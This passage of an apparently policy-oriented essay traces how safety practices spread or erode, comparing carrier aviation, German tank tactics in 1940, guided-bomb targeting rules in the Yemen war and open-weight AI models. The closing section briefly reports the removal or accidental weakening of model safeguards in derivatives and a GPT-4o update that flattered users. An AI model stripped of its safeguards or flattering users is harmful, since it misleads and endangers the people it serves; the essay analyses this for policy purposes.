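The last part of the improvement is especially hard to attribute to a single cause. *Prof Rubel on lean manning* (CDR Salamander, 2009), a naval affairs blog post, reproduces Rubel's memories of returning to a squadron in 1988. He felt less pressure to fly than he had in the 1970s and early 1980s, and officers now weighed the risk of a flight against the need for it. But the squadron flew the new Hornet, which he considered safer and more reliable than its predecessors. Crews also had fewer unfamiliar aircraft to master by then. Twenty-two types of Navy fighter made their first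 flights between 1945 and 1959, but only five did in the next 46 years.

Most of the people killed in naval accidents during this period were the Navy's own personnel. Crashes also destroyed expensive aircraft, and by 1959 the Navy estimated that replacement training had already saved it about $40 million. Despite these strong incentives to make flying safer, the Navy took more than a decade after jets arrived in numbers to standardise how pilots flew them. Reform may be even slower when accidents mainly harm people outside the organisation.

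Such harm can prompt reform, though, when everyone can see who caused it. In January 1996 a Navy F-14 crashed into houses near Nashville's airport, killing both crew members and three people on the ground. It was the squadron's fourth major mishap in about a year. The publicity led the Navy's leaders to demand action, and a special board was given the task of halving human-error accidents by 2000. People could trace the Nashville crash to one squadron within hours, but it may take much longer to find out which AI model an attacker used or who removed its safeguards.

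### What China has copied

China commissioned its first carrier, the Liaoning, in 2012, having bought the unfinished Soviet hull from Ukraine. The ship has an angled deck and an optical landing aid, which both derive from the British inventions of 1951. Chinese television footage from 2012 showed deck crews in colour-coded jerseys, using launch signals very like those of the US Navy. The colours show who does which job on a crowded, noisy deck, and they are easy to copy because anyone can watch American crews on film.

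Flying skills are harder to pick up that way. In October 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence warned that China was recruiting former British military pilots to train its own. American prosecutors have accused a former US Marine Corps pilot of teaching Chinese pilots to land on carriers, which he denies. If these accounts are right, China has been trying to buy the tacit knowledge that the British and American navies once exchanged as allies. China does not publish accident figures like the US Navy's, so outsiders cannot tell how safe its carrier operations have become, even though it has adopted the jerseys and hand signals.

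## Tank warfare from Britain to Germany

The British inventions that made carrier flying safer also made carriers more effective, so the US Navy had two reasons to adopt them. With tanks, however, the adopter gained by skipping precautions. Britain built the first tanks and, in the late 1920s, ran the first trials of a fully mechanised force. The German army used tanks to defeat France in May 1940. It advanced quickly partly because its commanders did not wait for their artillery or stop to protect their flanks, which British and French officers thought an attacker should do.

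### British tanks and trials

According to the National Army Museum, Britain ordered its first 100 tanks on 12 February 1916, after trials of a prototype called Mother. The army wanted a machine that could cross the ground between the trenches under fire and break into the enemy's defences. Murray and Millett (2012), in *Armored warfare*, describe the tanks of 1917 and 1918 as slow, uncomfortable and unreliable. In 1918 the staff officer J. F. C. Fuller proposed Plan 1919, in which faster tanks would drive past the front line and attack German headquarters, leaving the troops at the front without orders. The war ended before anyone could try it.

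The army returned to such ideas in 1927. The war minister announced in Parliament that an experimental force would come under Colonel Collins's command at Tidworth on 1 May (Hansard, 1927). The force combined tanks with machine-gunners, motorised artillery and engineers. Their vehicles differed so much that the units could move together only very slowly, and some tank officers concluded that tanks would do better alone.

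The exercises did little to support that conclusion. Kuo (2021) recounts in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* that in 1927 an infantry division marched overnight and reached a hill before the mechanised force could take it. In 1928 the same division, reinforced with some tanks and artillery, fought the force to a stalemate. That November the war minister told Parliament that the force had "fulfilled its purpose" and would disperse, though he promised two new groups of mechanised units (Hansard, 1928). In 1934 the army sent tanks, motorised infantry and artillery to break through an unmechanised division and destroy its supply and command centres. The defenders got behind the attackers and blocked their retreat with mines and anti-tank guns.

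Supporters of all-tank forces had an explanation for each poor result. Basil Liddell Hart, a former captain and prolific military writer, complained that the umpires overrated anti-tank guns, because the exercises used flags to represent them and an army could afford far more flags than guns. Tank officers blamed the 1934 defeat on the commander. The supporters had some grounds for complaint, since the director of the 1928 exercises had designed them to expose the force's weaknesses. Despite the exercise results, the army went on to build armoured divisions that consisted largely of tanks, and the last version before the war had only one infantry battalion. Kuo attributes this to a shortage of money and a growing list of duties. Tanks seemed to offer more fighting power with fewer men, so senior officers were inclined to believe in them.

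### What the German army added

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to own tanks, so German officers learned about them partly from British experience and manuals. Germany's first mass-produced tank, the Panzer I, was derived from a British machine-gun carrier. But by 1929 Heinz Guderian, the best-known German advocate of tanks, had decided that tanks needed infantry, artillery and engineers able to keep up with them. In 1931 he tried out a small mixed force with dummy tanks, and in 1935 Germany formed its first three armoured (panzer) divisions.

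These divisions had too many tanks at first, but the army corrected this after invading Poland in 1939. By May 1940 a panzer division normally had three infantry battalions, plus artillery and engineers. Its headquarters staff had practised commanding whatever mix of troops a task required. Kuo regards this as an extension of the methods the German army had developed by 1918, sped up by engines and radios.

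Guderian had worked with military radio in 1914 and insisted on a radio in every tank. French units often had one only in the commander's tank and signalled to the rest with flags. In the early 1930s, the British army developed radios that stayed on the right frequency in a moving tank, but they were expensive and were slow to reach individual tanks.

German commanders also gave subordinates a goal and left the method to them. An officer with orders to secure a river crossing could choose another site without asking permission if the first was blocked. This tradition, which was older than the tank, worked because officers had studied the same doctrine and could guess what their colleagues would do. Senior commanders travelled near the front, where they could see the situation for themselves and change orders by radio. Germany's success with these methods fits Horowitz's prediction that innovations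 requiring major reorganisation can favour newcomers.

### How French and British commanders controlled an attack

The French army called its approach the *methodical battle*. Artillery shelled the enemy's position, and then infantry advanced with help from tanks. An article in Small Wars Journal describes how units moved on a strict timetable between *phase lines*, which are lines on the map where advancing troops stop. At each line, officers could report their positions, close any gaps between units and bring the guns forward before headquarters ordered the next advance.

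These pauses made it less likely that a battalion would run ahead and lose its artillery support, come under fire from its own side's guns or leave a gap that the enemy could enter. They also helped headquarters know where everyone was, which mattered when few units had radios. The New York Journal of Books review of Lloyd Clark's *Blitzkrieg* links the French preference for centralised command to the huge casualties at battles such as Verdun. French leaders wanted to win the next war without losing so many men.

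The British army had used similar controls on the Western Front. In 1918 its infantry often followed a creeping barrage, a line of shellfire that moved forward at a set pace. A central fire plan coordinated the guns, but it was difficult to change if one battalion advanced faster than expected. Without such coordination, troops risked being shelled by their own side. Within hours of the invasion of Poland, German gunners fired blindly into morning fog, against orders, and their shells fell on both sides of Guderian.

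### From the Meuse to the Channel

France and Germany each had about 2,400 tanks on the western front in May 1940, according to Doughty in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*. The French had spread many of theirs along the border to support infantry. The Germans sent seven of their ten panzer divisions through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that seemed impassable to a large mechanised force. Another German attack further north drew the best Allied troops into Belgium.

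Guderian's corps crossed the river Meuse near Sedan on 13 May. *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France* (Jennings, 2024), a study by a US Army officer, calls the German dive-bombers "vertical artillery". They attacked the French defences while infantry and engineers crossed, so Guderian had to bring fewer heavy guns and less ammunition along the narrow forest roads. He was also lucky. The day before, his superior, Ewald von Kleist, had asked for high-altitude bombing instead, which could easily have hit the German troops in the river, but the air force did not act on the request in time.

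Standard practice after the crossing was to pause and bring up the artillery. Guderian instead risked advancing immediately towards the English Channel, without waiting for slower infantry divisions to protect his flanks. His officers could keep moving because they knew the goal and did not need a new plan from headquarters for every stage.

The French commanders' methods made this speed more damaging. They needed time to locate the enemy, assemble troops and coordinate an attack, and by then the Germans had often moved on. Roncolato (1996) argues that French planners had concentrated on their own army's procedures and assumed that a battle would unfold at about the pace of 1916. A defence built on that assumption could contain a slow attack, but commanders had no quick way to move units against tanks already behind them.

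Guderian also weakened his superiors' control over him. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* quotes the historian Günter Roth, who wrote that Guderian broke out of Sedan on his own initiative, against the instructions of Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff. Jennings adds that when Guderian's superiors later ordered him to halt, he misleadingly called his continued advance a "reconnaissance in force".

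The superiors' fears were reasonable. German scouts sometimes drove a day's march ahead of the slower units, and a strong attack on the long column between them could have cut off the tanks. The army had prepared for one of the risks by giving Kleist's group extra trucks that could carry 4,800 tons of supplies, but it had no such protection for the flanks. On 21 May, British tanks struck the side of Erwin Rommel's division near Arras, and the Germans stopped them only by firing anti-aircraft guns and howitzers at them.

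The attack at Arras failed, but it alarmed senior German commanders. Three days later Hitler halted the tanks short of Dunkirk, and most of the British force escaped by sea. HistoryNet calls the halt order "often-explained but still inexplicable". In hindsight the order was too cautious, but the earlier gamble had succeeded partly because the Allies never struck the German flanks in strength. A larger, better-coordinated attack might have made Halder's instructions look wise.

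### Whether blitzkrieg was a doctrine

People later called this way of fighting *blitzkrieg*, or lightning war, and many assumed that Germany had planned it for years. According to Roth's summary of *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, Frieser argues that it is a myth that the German high command planned and carried out the campaign as a blitzkrieg. Halder at first opposed the plan to cut through the Ardennes, and Hitler's intervention secured its adoption. Nobody had calculated in advance how much momentum Guderian's breakout would give the attack. Richardson's US Army study, *Fall Gelb & the German Blitzkrieg of 1940*, likewise concludes that the campaign was not a major breakthrough in planning large operations.

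The army's equipment supports Frieser. Most German soldiers still moved on foot or by rail, and Tuck (2023) notes that the German army used more horses in the Second World War than the British army had in the First. But Frieser's argument is only about whether the high command had a doctrine of lightning war. Panzer divisions, tank radios and the habit of leaving decisions to junior officers existed before May 1940 and made Guderian's improvisation possible.

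If Frieser is right, the German army never decided to abandon the usual precautions. A few commanders abandoned them because the army gave them latitude, and they sometimes misled superiors who tried to stop them. Similarly, a manager under pressure at a company that adopts AI might skip a required check without changing the written policy.

Other historians put less weight on tactics. Intersec (2024) quotes Don W. Alexander's view that the French lost on the Meuse because their strategy sent their best forces to the wrong place, not because their tactics were outdated. It describes the battle of Gembloux, in Belgium on 14 and 15 May, as a fairer test of the two armies' methods. French infantry and artillery held off German tanks there, but had to withdraw because the Germans had broken through further south. This is good evidence that methodical defence could work when the defenders were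 in the right place. The looser German methods therefore explain the race to the Channel better than the initial breakthrough.

### What Germany took from Liddell Hart and Fuller

Liddell Hart advocated a defensive strategy in the 1930s, and the fall of France ruined his reputation. After the war he encouraged the belief that British thinkers had invented blitzkrieg and that only the Germans had listened. The political scientist John Mearsheimer attacked this account in a 1988 book. According to Luvaas's *Liddell Hart and the Mearsheimer Critique*, Mearsheimer accused Liddell Hart of manipulating both the record of his mistaken views in the 1930s and the testimonials that German generals had given him.

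The historian Brian Bond took a position between the two. According to an online essay, *Basil Liddel Hart*, Bond accepted that Liddell Hart's work of the 1920s had influenced German officers but thought the later work had not, and he gave Fuller similar credit. This is more plausible than either extreme, since the Germans studied British ideas in the 1920s, before they had panzer divisions.

How German planners used those ideas is clearer than where the ideas came from. They shared Fuller's interest in striking deep behind the front, but rejected the all-tank force that he and other British officers favoured. Kuo points out that the British army, often accused of ignoring its reformers, came closer to trying such a force than the Germans did.

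### Limits of the comparison

Britain was the first to use the tank, and France built its own during the First World War, so the campaign of 1940 was mainly a contest between two later users, France and Germany. Britain's army met Germany's more directly in North Africa, where British forces usually had more tanks and guns. Yet from March 1941 to June 1942 they suffered a series of defeats and lost tanks at a high rate. German troops lured British tanks towards hidden anti-tank guns, and British armoured units often attacked without the infantry and artillery that could have dealt with those guns.

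Kuo finds that British performance improved in the second half of 1942 as commanders restored cooperation between infantry and artillery. This was not the only cause, since new American tanks had also arrived by the autumn. Still, Britain had given up an established safeguard against anti-tank guns while Germany had kept one, so dropping old precautions was not an advantage in itself.

Phase lines and fire plans also differ from most AI safety practices because they protected the army that used them, whereas refusals, for example, mostly protect people outside the organisation using the AI. A commander who ignored phase lines and fire plans risked losing a battle or shelling his own men. The closest AI equivalent of a phase line is a rule that an AI agent must stop for human approval before each important step. An adopter that drops the rule will get faster work but suffer many of the resulting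 mistakes itself.

The tank case supports only the claim that an adopter may gain its advantage by discarding controls that earlier users thought prudent. In 1940, the controls that Guderian ignored would have slowed his advance, and speed mattered more than usual because his opponents reacted slowly. He could have lost his corps by making the same decision against an enemy that reacted faster.

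## Precision-guided munitions and the rules for using them

When a pilot bombs the wrong building, the dead are mostly civilians and the pilot usually flies home unharmed, whereas a German commander who outran his artillery in 1940 endangered his own men. The United States used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam and later wrote detailed rules to limit civilian deaths. From 2015, Saudi Arabia and its allies dropped American guided bombs on Yemen. They had some of the American rules, some American training and, for a few months, close American advice.

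### How guided weapons work and who has them

A guided munition can steer after launch. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) limits the term to weapons that actively home on a target or aim-point after they are fired or dropped. For a laser-guided bomb, a pilot or a soldier on the ground points a laser at the target. A sensor in the bomb's nose detects the reflected light, and fins steer the bomb towards it. A satellite-guided bomb flies to a set of coordinates. Both kinds can hit one part of a building, but if someone chooses the wrong target, such as a hospital, they will hit it just as accurately.

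No single country invented guided weapons. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions* (Watts, 2006) reports that two German glide bombs sank the Italian battleship Roma in September 1943, the same year that an American torpedo homing on sound sank its first submarine. The United States invented the laser-guided bomb and first used it in Vietnam in 1968. In 1972 its aircraft used these bombs to wreck the Thanh Hoa bridge, which had survived years of raids with unguided bombs.

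The United States sold guided weapons to its allies, and other countries developed their own. Horowitz says in *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that essentially any country and some armed groups can now carry out some kind of precision strike. He calls this "precise mass" and attributes it to the spread of guidance technology, advances in AI and autonomy, and commercial manufacturing. For almost two years the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, fired guided drones at American ships in the Red Sea. Horowitz puts the price of each drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and that of each missile the US Navy fired back at $2 million. The Houthis acquired their drones without any American training in how to spare civilians.

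### Rules that came decades after the bomb

American forces kept some lists of forbidden targets before they had a full system. The *USAF Intel Targeting Guide* includes a joint "no-fire" list from the Gulf War of 1991. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) combined two documents from 2007, a policy on no-strike lists and a manual for estimating harm to civilians. It also recognised training that analysts had completed since the end of 2005, so the standard method was in use by then, 37 years after the first laser-guided bombs. A country that bought such bombs in the 1980s could not have received this system with them.

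A *no-strike list* names places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. Under the 2009 instruction, analysts had to treat a building as civilian if they did not know its purpose. A hospital could lose its protection if the enemy used it for military purposes and ignored a warning. Normally, only the regional commander or someone acting for them could change a site's status, with exceptions for urgent targets and troops under fire.

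Planners also checked each proposed target in several stages. In the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing on the process, intelligence staff first ask whether the evidence supports the target. A further review covers whether the strike would be legal and would help the commander. If a strike may have harmed civilians, investigators try to find out what went wrong and whether the same mistake has happened before.

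### Estimating the harm from one strike

*Collateral damage estimation* is a method for predicting how much harm an attack will do to people and property other than the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduced it to five questions:

1. Is this definitely the right object, and is it a lawful target?
2. Are there civilians or protected sites within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon or method of attack reduce the harm and still achieve the aim?
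4. If not, how many civilians is the attack likely to injure or kill?
5. Would that be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must a more senior person decide?

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a weapons store next to a covered market. Analysts work through up to five levels of assessment and stop as soon as the risk is low enough. At level 1, they confirm what the building is and draw a boundary around it. They then measure outwards from the boundary by the greatest distance at which almost any conventional American weapon could cause harm. If they find nothing civilian inside this area, the commander can choose nearly any weapon. In this case the market is inside it, so they continue to level 2.

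At level 2 the analysts consider a narrower class of weapon, such as guided bombs, which need a smaller margin for error. At level 3 they choose a particular bomb and fuse. At these first three levels, they aim for a less than 10 per cent chance that fragments or debris will seriously wound or kill a person standing nearby. If the market is still too close, at level 4 they add a delayed fuse, so that the bomb explodes inside the store or underground. They also choose a direction of approach so that a bomb that overshoots would travel away from the market. The limit at this level is 1 per cent structural damage to neighbouring buildings.

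If these measures are not enough, the analysts estimate casualties at level 5:

estimated casualties = affected area × people per unit of area × casualty factor

The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area whom the analysts expect the strike to kill or injure. In an invented example, 8,000 square feet of the market lies within range, with five people per 1,000 square feet during the day. With a casualty factor of 0.25, the estimate is 8 × 5 × 0.25, or 10 people. At night, with 0.2 people per 1,000 square feet, the estimate is 0.4, which the analysts round up to 1. The commander might therefore wait until dark. In 2009 the rules for a particular operation set a casualty limit, and a strike expected to exceed it might need approval from the defence secretary or the president.

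The method leaves out malfunctioning bombs, crew mistakes, and people who happen to walk or drive past. The 2009 instruction notes that most incidents of collateral damage resulted from misidentifying the target. If analysts mistake a wedding for a meeting of fighters, the later calculations will count the neighbours as civilians but not the guests.

The standard course took 40 hours, including practical exercises and an examination, so a foreign officer could learn the method in about a week. Applying it in a war is much harder. The instruction required recent photographs, usually no more than 90 days old, and local estimates of how many people were in different kinds of building by day and by night. The method also depended on commanders who would delay or cancel a strike when the estimated harm to civilians was too high.

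### What the Saudi-led coalition received

In March 2015 a coalition of Saudi Arabia and nine other countries began bombing the Houthis, who had seized Yemen's capital, Sanaa, the previous September. *Promoting Civilian Protection during Security Assistance* (Lewis, 2019), a study for the American defence research institute CNA, gives the fullest account of American help to the coalition. Larry Lewis had advised the coalition on civilian protection for the State Department, so he knew the campaign first-hand but was partly judging his own work.

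The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to its report *State and DOD Need Better Information on Civilian Impacts* (2022), American military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates totalled at least $54.6 billion in fiscal years 2015 to 2021. Most of this was the value of sales agreements, and the Pentagon had collected only about a third of the money. The total also includes air defences and other equipment that had little to do with bombing Yemen. Separately, GAO had earlier identified about $300 million in fuel, refuelling flights and similar support for operations in Yemen.

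Help with protecting civilians was smaller and mostly came later. About two dozen American personnel joined a planning cell in Riyadh in 2015 to advise on intelligence and the technical side of targeting. Lewis writes that civilian casualties were not part of the cell's mandate, though American officials later told GAO that it had advised on them. Military lawyers travelled to Riyadh to review the law of war with coalition officers, and Lewis began his advisory work in October 2015. Reuters reported in 2016 that American officials had also given the coalition lists of sites to avoid.

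The United States taught the law of war at the Saudi War College from 2017 and began quarterly seminars on civilian harm in October 2018. In November 2019, more than four years after the Saudi-led coalition began bombing Yemen, the Pentagon started to require buyers of certain bombs and missiles to be able to estimate collateral damage or to acquire that ability with the weapons. An agreement to train Saudi forces in targeting, including collateral damage estimation, took effect only in January 2020.

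### What pilots did with the no-strike list

The coalition had a no-strike list, but its pilots, like those of most modern strike aircraft, could not see it from the cockpit. They could check a location only by calling headquarters, which coalition rules did not require. Lewis found that pilots sometimes attacked without calling, including in several strikes on hospitals run by the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières in late 2015 and early 2016.

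In most of the harmful strikes he examined, a pilot and someone on the ground had arranged the attack at short notice. American forces use specially trained controllers for this work, but the coalition relied on volunteers without that training, some of whom urged pilots to attack quickly. In one case, the crew could have avoided civilian casualties by waiting ten minutes for a vehicle to leave a populated area. The coalition had the list but lacked the training and procedures that made it useful.

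In October 2016 the coalition bombed a funeral hall in Sanaa, killing about 150 people and wounding several hundred. On 9 August 2018 it hit a bus in a market that was carrying children on a school trip. The strike killed more than 40 children, according to a State Department memo cited by GAO. The coalition admitted mistakes in following its rules of engagement but maintained that the bus was a legitimate target. Outside investigators identified the bomb as an American laser-guided GBU-12.

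Lewis calculated casualty rates for 2016 to 2018 from public reports collected by the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project.

| Year | Coalition operations | Operations that harmed civilians | Share | Civilians killed | Civilians wounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,980 | 410 | 8.2% | 1,820 | 1,535 |
| 2017 | 4,458 | 375 | 8.4% | 1,448 | 700 |
| 2018 | 3,838 | 562 | 14.6% | 1,383 | 1,205 |

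Civilian deaths fell by 24 per cent between 2016 and 2018, but operations also fell by 23 per cent. The coalition killed about 365 civilians per 1,000 operations in 2016 and 360 in 2018, so there is little sign that it became more careful. Harmful strikes became more frequent, but each killed or injured fewer people on average. Better reporting of small incidents could explain part of that change. The United Nations estimated that about 23,000 coalition airstrikes killed or injured more than 18,000 civilians between March 2015 and August 2021.

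Lewis attributes most of the incidents he examined from 2015 and 2016 to inexperience and poor procedures, though he does not rule out war crimes. A UN expert group was harsher, reporting in 2021 that coalition airstrikes may have broken the law of war and that some may amount to war crimes.

### Advice that helped for a few months

Coalition officers were receptive to Lewis's early advice and changed their rules of engagement to follow American practice more closely. He reports that they made fewer strikes on the most problematic kinds of target, and moderately fewer problematic strikes overall, from the end of 2015 until a ceasefire in April 2016. General lectures on the law had not achieved this. In his view, the advice worked because it started from the coalition's own recent mistakes.

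This is the best evidence that an American practice spread to the coalition, but Lewis gives no monthly figures for the period, and his casualty data start only in 2016. Diplomatic pressure may also have contributed.

The improvement did not last. During the ceasefire the United States closed its planning cell, and the coalition reassigned some of the officers who had made the changes. Fighting resumed in August 2016, and within weeks the coalition had hit a hospital, a school and a potato chip factory. Those officers evidently took much of the tacit knowledge with them.

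The coalition had meanwhile also copied the practice of investigating strikes that might have harmed civilians. With British and American help, it set up the Joint Incidents Assessment Team, modelled on investigation teams in Afghanistan. The team's public statements were often defensive. After the coalition hit an aid convoy, for example, a press summary blamed the aid organisation for poor coordination. But when Lewis visited in September 2016, he found that the team's internal reports were more detailed and self-critical, and that other Saudi officials had rewritten the press releases. The team had already identified the faults that contributed to the funeral hall strike, but it had no reliable way to make the air force correct them.

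According to State Department records that GAO reviewed, the team had completed 219 investigations by March 2021 and reported on 48 of them in press briefings. It found the coalition responsible for civilian casualties in eight cases and for damage to civilian property in four. It recommended compensation where appropriate and legal action against officers in two cases. In some other cases it blamed a "technical error". The UN experts objected that it kept reaching this conclusion without any apparent change in the coalition's procedures.

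The US Navy had strong reasons to make carrier flying safer, because crashes killed its own crews. A Saudi pilot who waited ten minutes or called headquarters accepted delay and perhaps danger to protect Yemeni civilians. Lewis argues that the bombing damaged Saudi Arabia's reputation and may have prolonged the war, but these harms were slow to appear and did not fall on the pilot or the controller.

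The United States did not use its leverage as a supplier consistently either. It stopped giving most of its advice in September 2016, partly because it was concerned about its own responsibility for the strikes. After the funeral bombing, it suspended several arms sales. In February 2017, the coalition asked for more help with investigations and a national policy on civilian casualties. The State Department withheld this help until Saudi Arabia could show progress, but at about the same time the new administration approved the transfer of guided bombs. Lewis instead recommends reducing weapons and operational support when a partner harms civilians, while continuing to advise it on how to stop.

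### What American agencies tracked

The United States checks whether buyers lose its weapons or pass them on without permission. For some sensitive items, American officials visit the storage sites every year and count every unit. In 2020 officials investigated claims that the UAE had transferred American armoured vehicles to its partners in Yemen without approval.

American officials paid much less attention to how buyers used the weapons. GAO found that from 2015 to 2021 the Pentagon reported no possible cases of Saudi or Emirati forces using American weapons for unauthorised purposes in Yemen. The State Department could not show that it had investigated any, despite detailed UN reports of strikes on hospitals, weddings and funerals. The American military office in Saudi Arabia told GAO that it did not track whether Saudi forces used American equipment in Yemen, and that it generally did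 not consider past use when preparing new sales.

Part of the difficulty was that neither department had defined "misuse", and officials said a strike that harmed civilians would not necessarily qualify. Foreign governments were also reluctant to share information about their operations. The Pentagon had studied casualty trends and some of its advisers' work, but it had not fully measured whether American training reduced civilian harm. GAO's findings therefore do not show how many civilians American weapons killed or how many deaths American training prevented.

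WTOP's *GAO* (2022) reports that the State Department disputed GAO's overall conclusion and said it had supplied evidence of oversight, but GAO did not change its view. In a reply that the Office of Senator Warren published, the Pentagon said the government seriously weighed all reports of civilian harm by its partners. In Garamone's *U.S. Works With Allies, Partners to Minimize Civilian Casualties*, American officials said they had spent more than two years building civilian protection into arms sales, and that no other arms exporter had such policies.

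Lewis proposes that American officials record civilian casualties from a partner's operations and reconstruct selected strikes, at a modest cost that they could add to the price of the weapons. Similarly, an AI developer that checks only whether customers have copied its model without permission will not find out what they are using it for.

### France's own system

The French armed forces' doctrine centre published its own guide to collateral damage estimation (CICDE, 2014), which sets out the law of war and a validated method for applying it. The guide presents the method as an aid to decisions and not as a restriction. The American instruction of 2009 similarly told commanders not to use an estimate as the only reason to delay an urgent strike.

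Allies could keep their own rules even when fighting beside American forces. According to the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing, the nationality of the aircraft determined which rules of engagement applied in Afghanistan. A French pilot therefore depended mainly on French rules and training, whatever bomb the aircraft carried. The Saudi-led coalition, by contrast, was still learning how to find and strike irregular fighters after it began bombing them.

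An established system does not guarantee careful strikes. UN investigators concluded that a French airstrike near the village of Bounti in Mali killed 19 civilians in January 2021. France denied this. American forces, who had the most developed system, bombed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015.

### Whether the United States has kept its own rules

The American practice that adopters copy keeps changing. In 2018 the Pentagon removed the numerical casualty limit from its doctrine, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that a numerical limit at least makes commanders discuss how many civilian deaths they would accept. The Pentagon answered that its estimation process was rigorous without a limit.

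In 2022, a year after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Pentagon expanded its protections with a plan to reduce civilian harm across the armed forces. It set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and advise commanders, and Congress wrote the centre into law. But in February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. In March, news organisations reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the centre and the office in charge of civilian-harm policy.

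These decisions do not prove that American strikes became more dangerous. Houthi media said that an American strike on a migrant detention centre in Saada killed at least 68 people in April 2025, but one strike, reported by the other side in the conflict, is not enough to establish the cause. An assessment described in Just Security's *Yemen War* archive found that the United States, Britain and the Netherlands were all unprepared to protect civilians in a large war. Saudi officers rewrote their rules in 2015 to match the practice of their supplier, the United States, which has since cut back some of its own protections.

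## What happens to safeguards when open-weight models are reused

The developer of an open-weight model often does not know who has a copy, or who has altered it and published the result for others to alter. American officials, by contrast, knew which governments had bought guided bombs, even if they did not track how those governments used them. Some of the developer's safeguards survive when a model is altered and republished, while others disappear without anyone deciding to remove them.

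### How widely people reuse open-weight models

Much of the reuse involves Chinese models. Mozilla counted seven Chinese open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection. Caixin Global's *Business Brief (Aug. 3)* (2026) reported that Chinese models held the top five places at the start of that month, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, put the number of derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models at over 100,000 in March 2026. That made Qwen the largest model family on Hugging Face.

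Price helps explain this popularity. Companies charge for models by the *token*, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. According to Luong, a million tokens cost $1.20 with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and $4.81 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in January 2026, although the two models scored the same on a general index of ability.

OpenRouter ranks models by the number of tokens they process, in both prompts and answers. A coding agent that keeps rereading a large program can use more tokens in an afternoon than hundreds of people asking short questions. Models that people choose for long automated jobs, where a low price matters most, therefore rank higher. Business Standard (2026), describing an earlier Mozilla report, noted that open models led in tokens but not in the number of requests. OpenRouter also leaves out requests that users keep private, and it cannot count the use of models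 that run on a company's own computers or that customers buy directly from the developer.

Download counts capture some of the use that OpenRouter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts Hugging Face downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month. But download counts don't measure how much each copy is used. One firm's test software may download the same model every night, while another firm may download it once and use it to serve a million customers.

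A count of a model's published derivatives, or altered versions, includes ones that nobody uses and misses ones that companies keep to themselves. Many derivatives are compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found eighteen direct derivatives of one IBM model, of which thirteen were compressed copies and only five had received further training. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face went to models that people had altered at least twice.

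*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent AI agents available at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all of them still relied on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. That may be changing. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that American companies were beginning to look abroad for models.

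### How safeguards weaken downstream

People can remove safeguards that a developer adds late in training, and Casper and colleagues write that thousands of published text models exist for this purpose. Most users would not need the skill to do this themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one professional team can publish an unsafe version for everyone else to download. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, developed the framework together.

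Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Suppose a hospital trains a downloaded model on its own discharge notes so that it writes better summaries. The notes contain nothing harmful, but the training may still make the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request. Tse and colleagues cite research in which harmless, commonly used datasets had this effect. Because its staff never ask for anything dangerous, the hospital will probably test only the summaries and may never notice that the safeguard has weakened.

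Corrections spread less reliably than the original model did. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to return all its users to an earlier version because it ran the model itself. It has no such control over copies of gpt-oss-120b. If OpenAI published a safer version, each company using the old one would have to find out about it, install it and perhaps repeat its own training. Developers can try to build an identifying signal into a model to recognise its derivatives, but Tse and colleagues consider methods for monitoring open-weight models underdeveloped.

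### Licences and documentation

Laufer and colleagues studied what derivative models inherit by collecting the public descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. People who upload a derivative can name the model they started from, so the researchers could build family trees and compare each model with its parent.

Derivative models had a different licence from their parent in 15 per cent of about 320,000 comparisons. Most of these roughly 48,000 changes were from licences with commercial or other restrictions to more permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses, including making pornography, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When makers of derivatives replaced this licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, two common software licences without such terms.

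Laufer and colleagues suggest that the attraction of openness outweighs the fear of legal action. Carelessness may matter as much. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reports that about half of the models it discusses had no licence, which suggests that many uploaders give licensing little thought. A new label does not necessarily cancel the original developer's terms, but someone who downloads the derivative and reads only the label will not know they exist.

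Meanwhile, *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that, weighted by downloads, licences with acceptable-use policies were replacing licences that allow any use. The two findings are compatible, because large developers may be adding restrictions to their original models while some of the people who adapt those models drop them.

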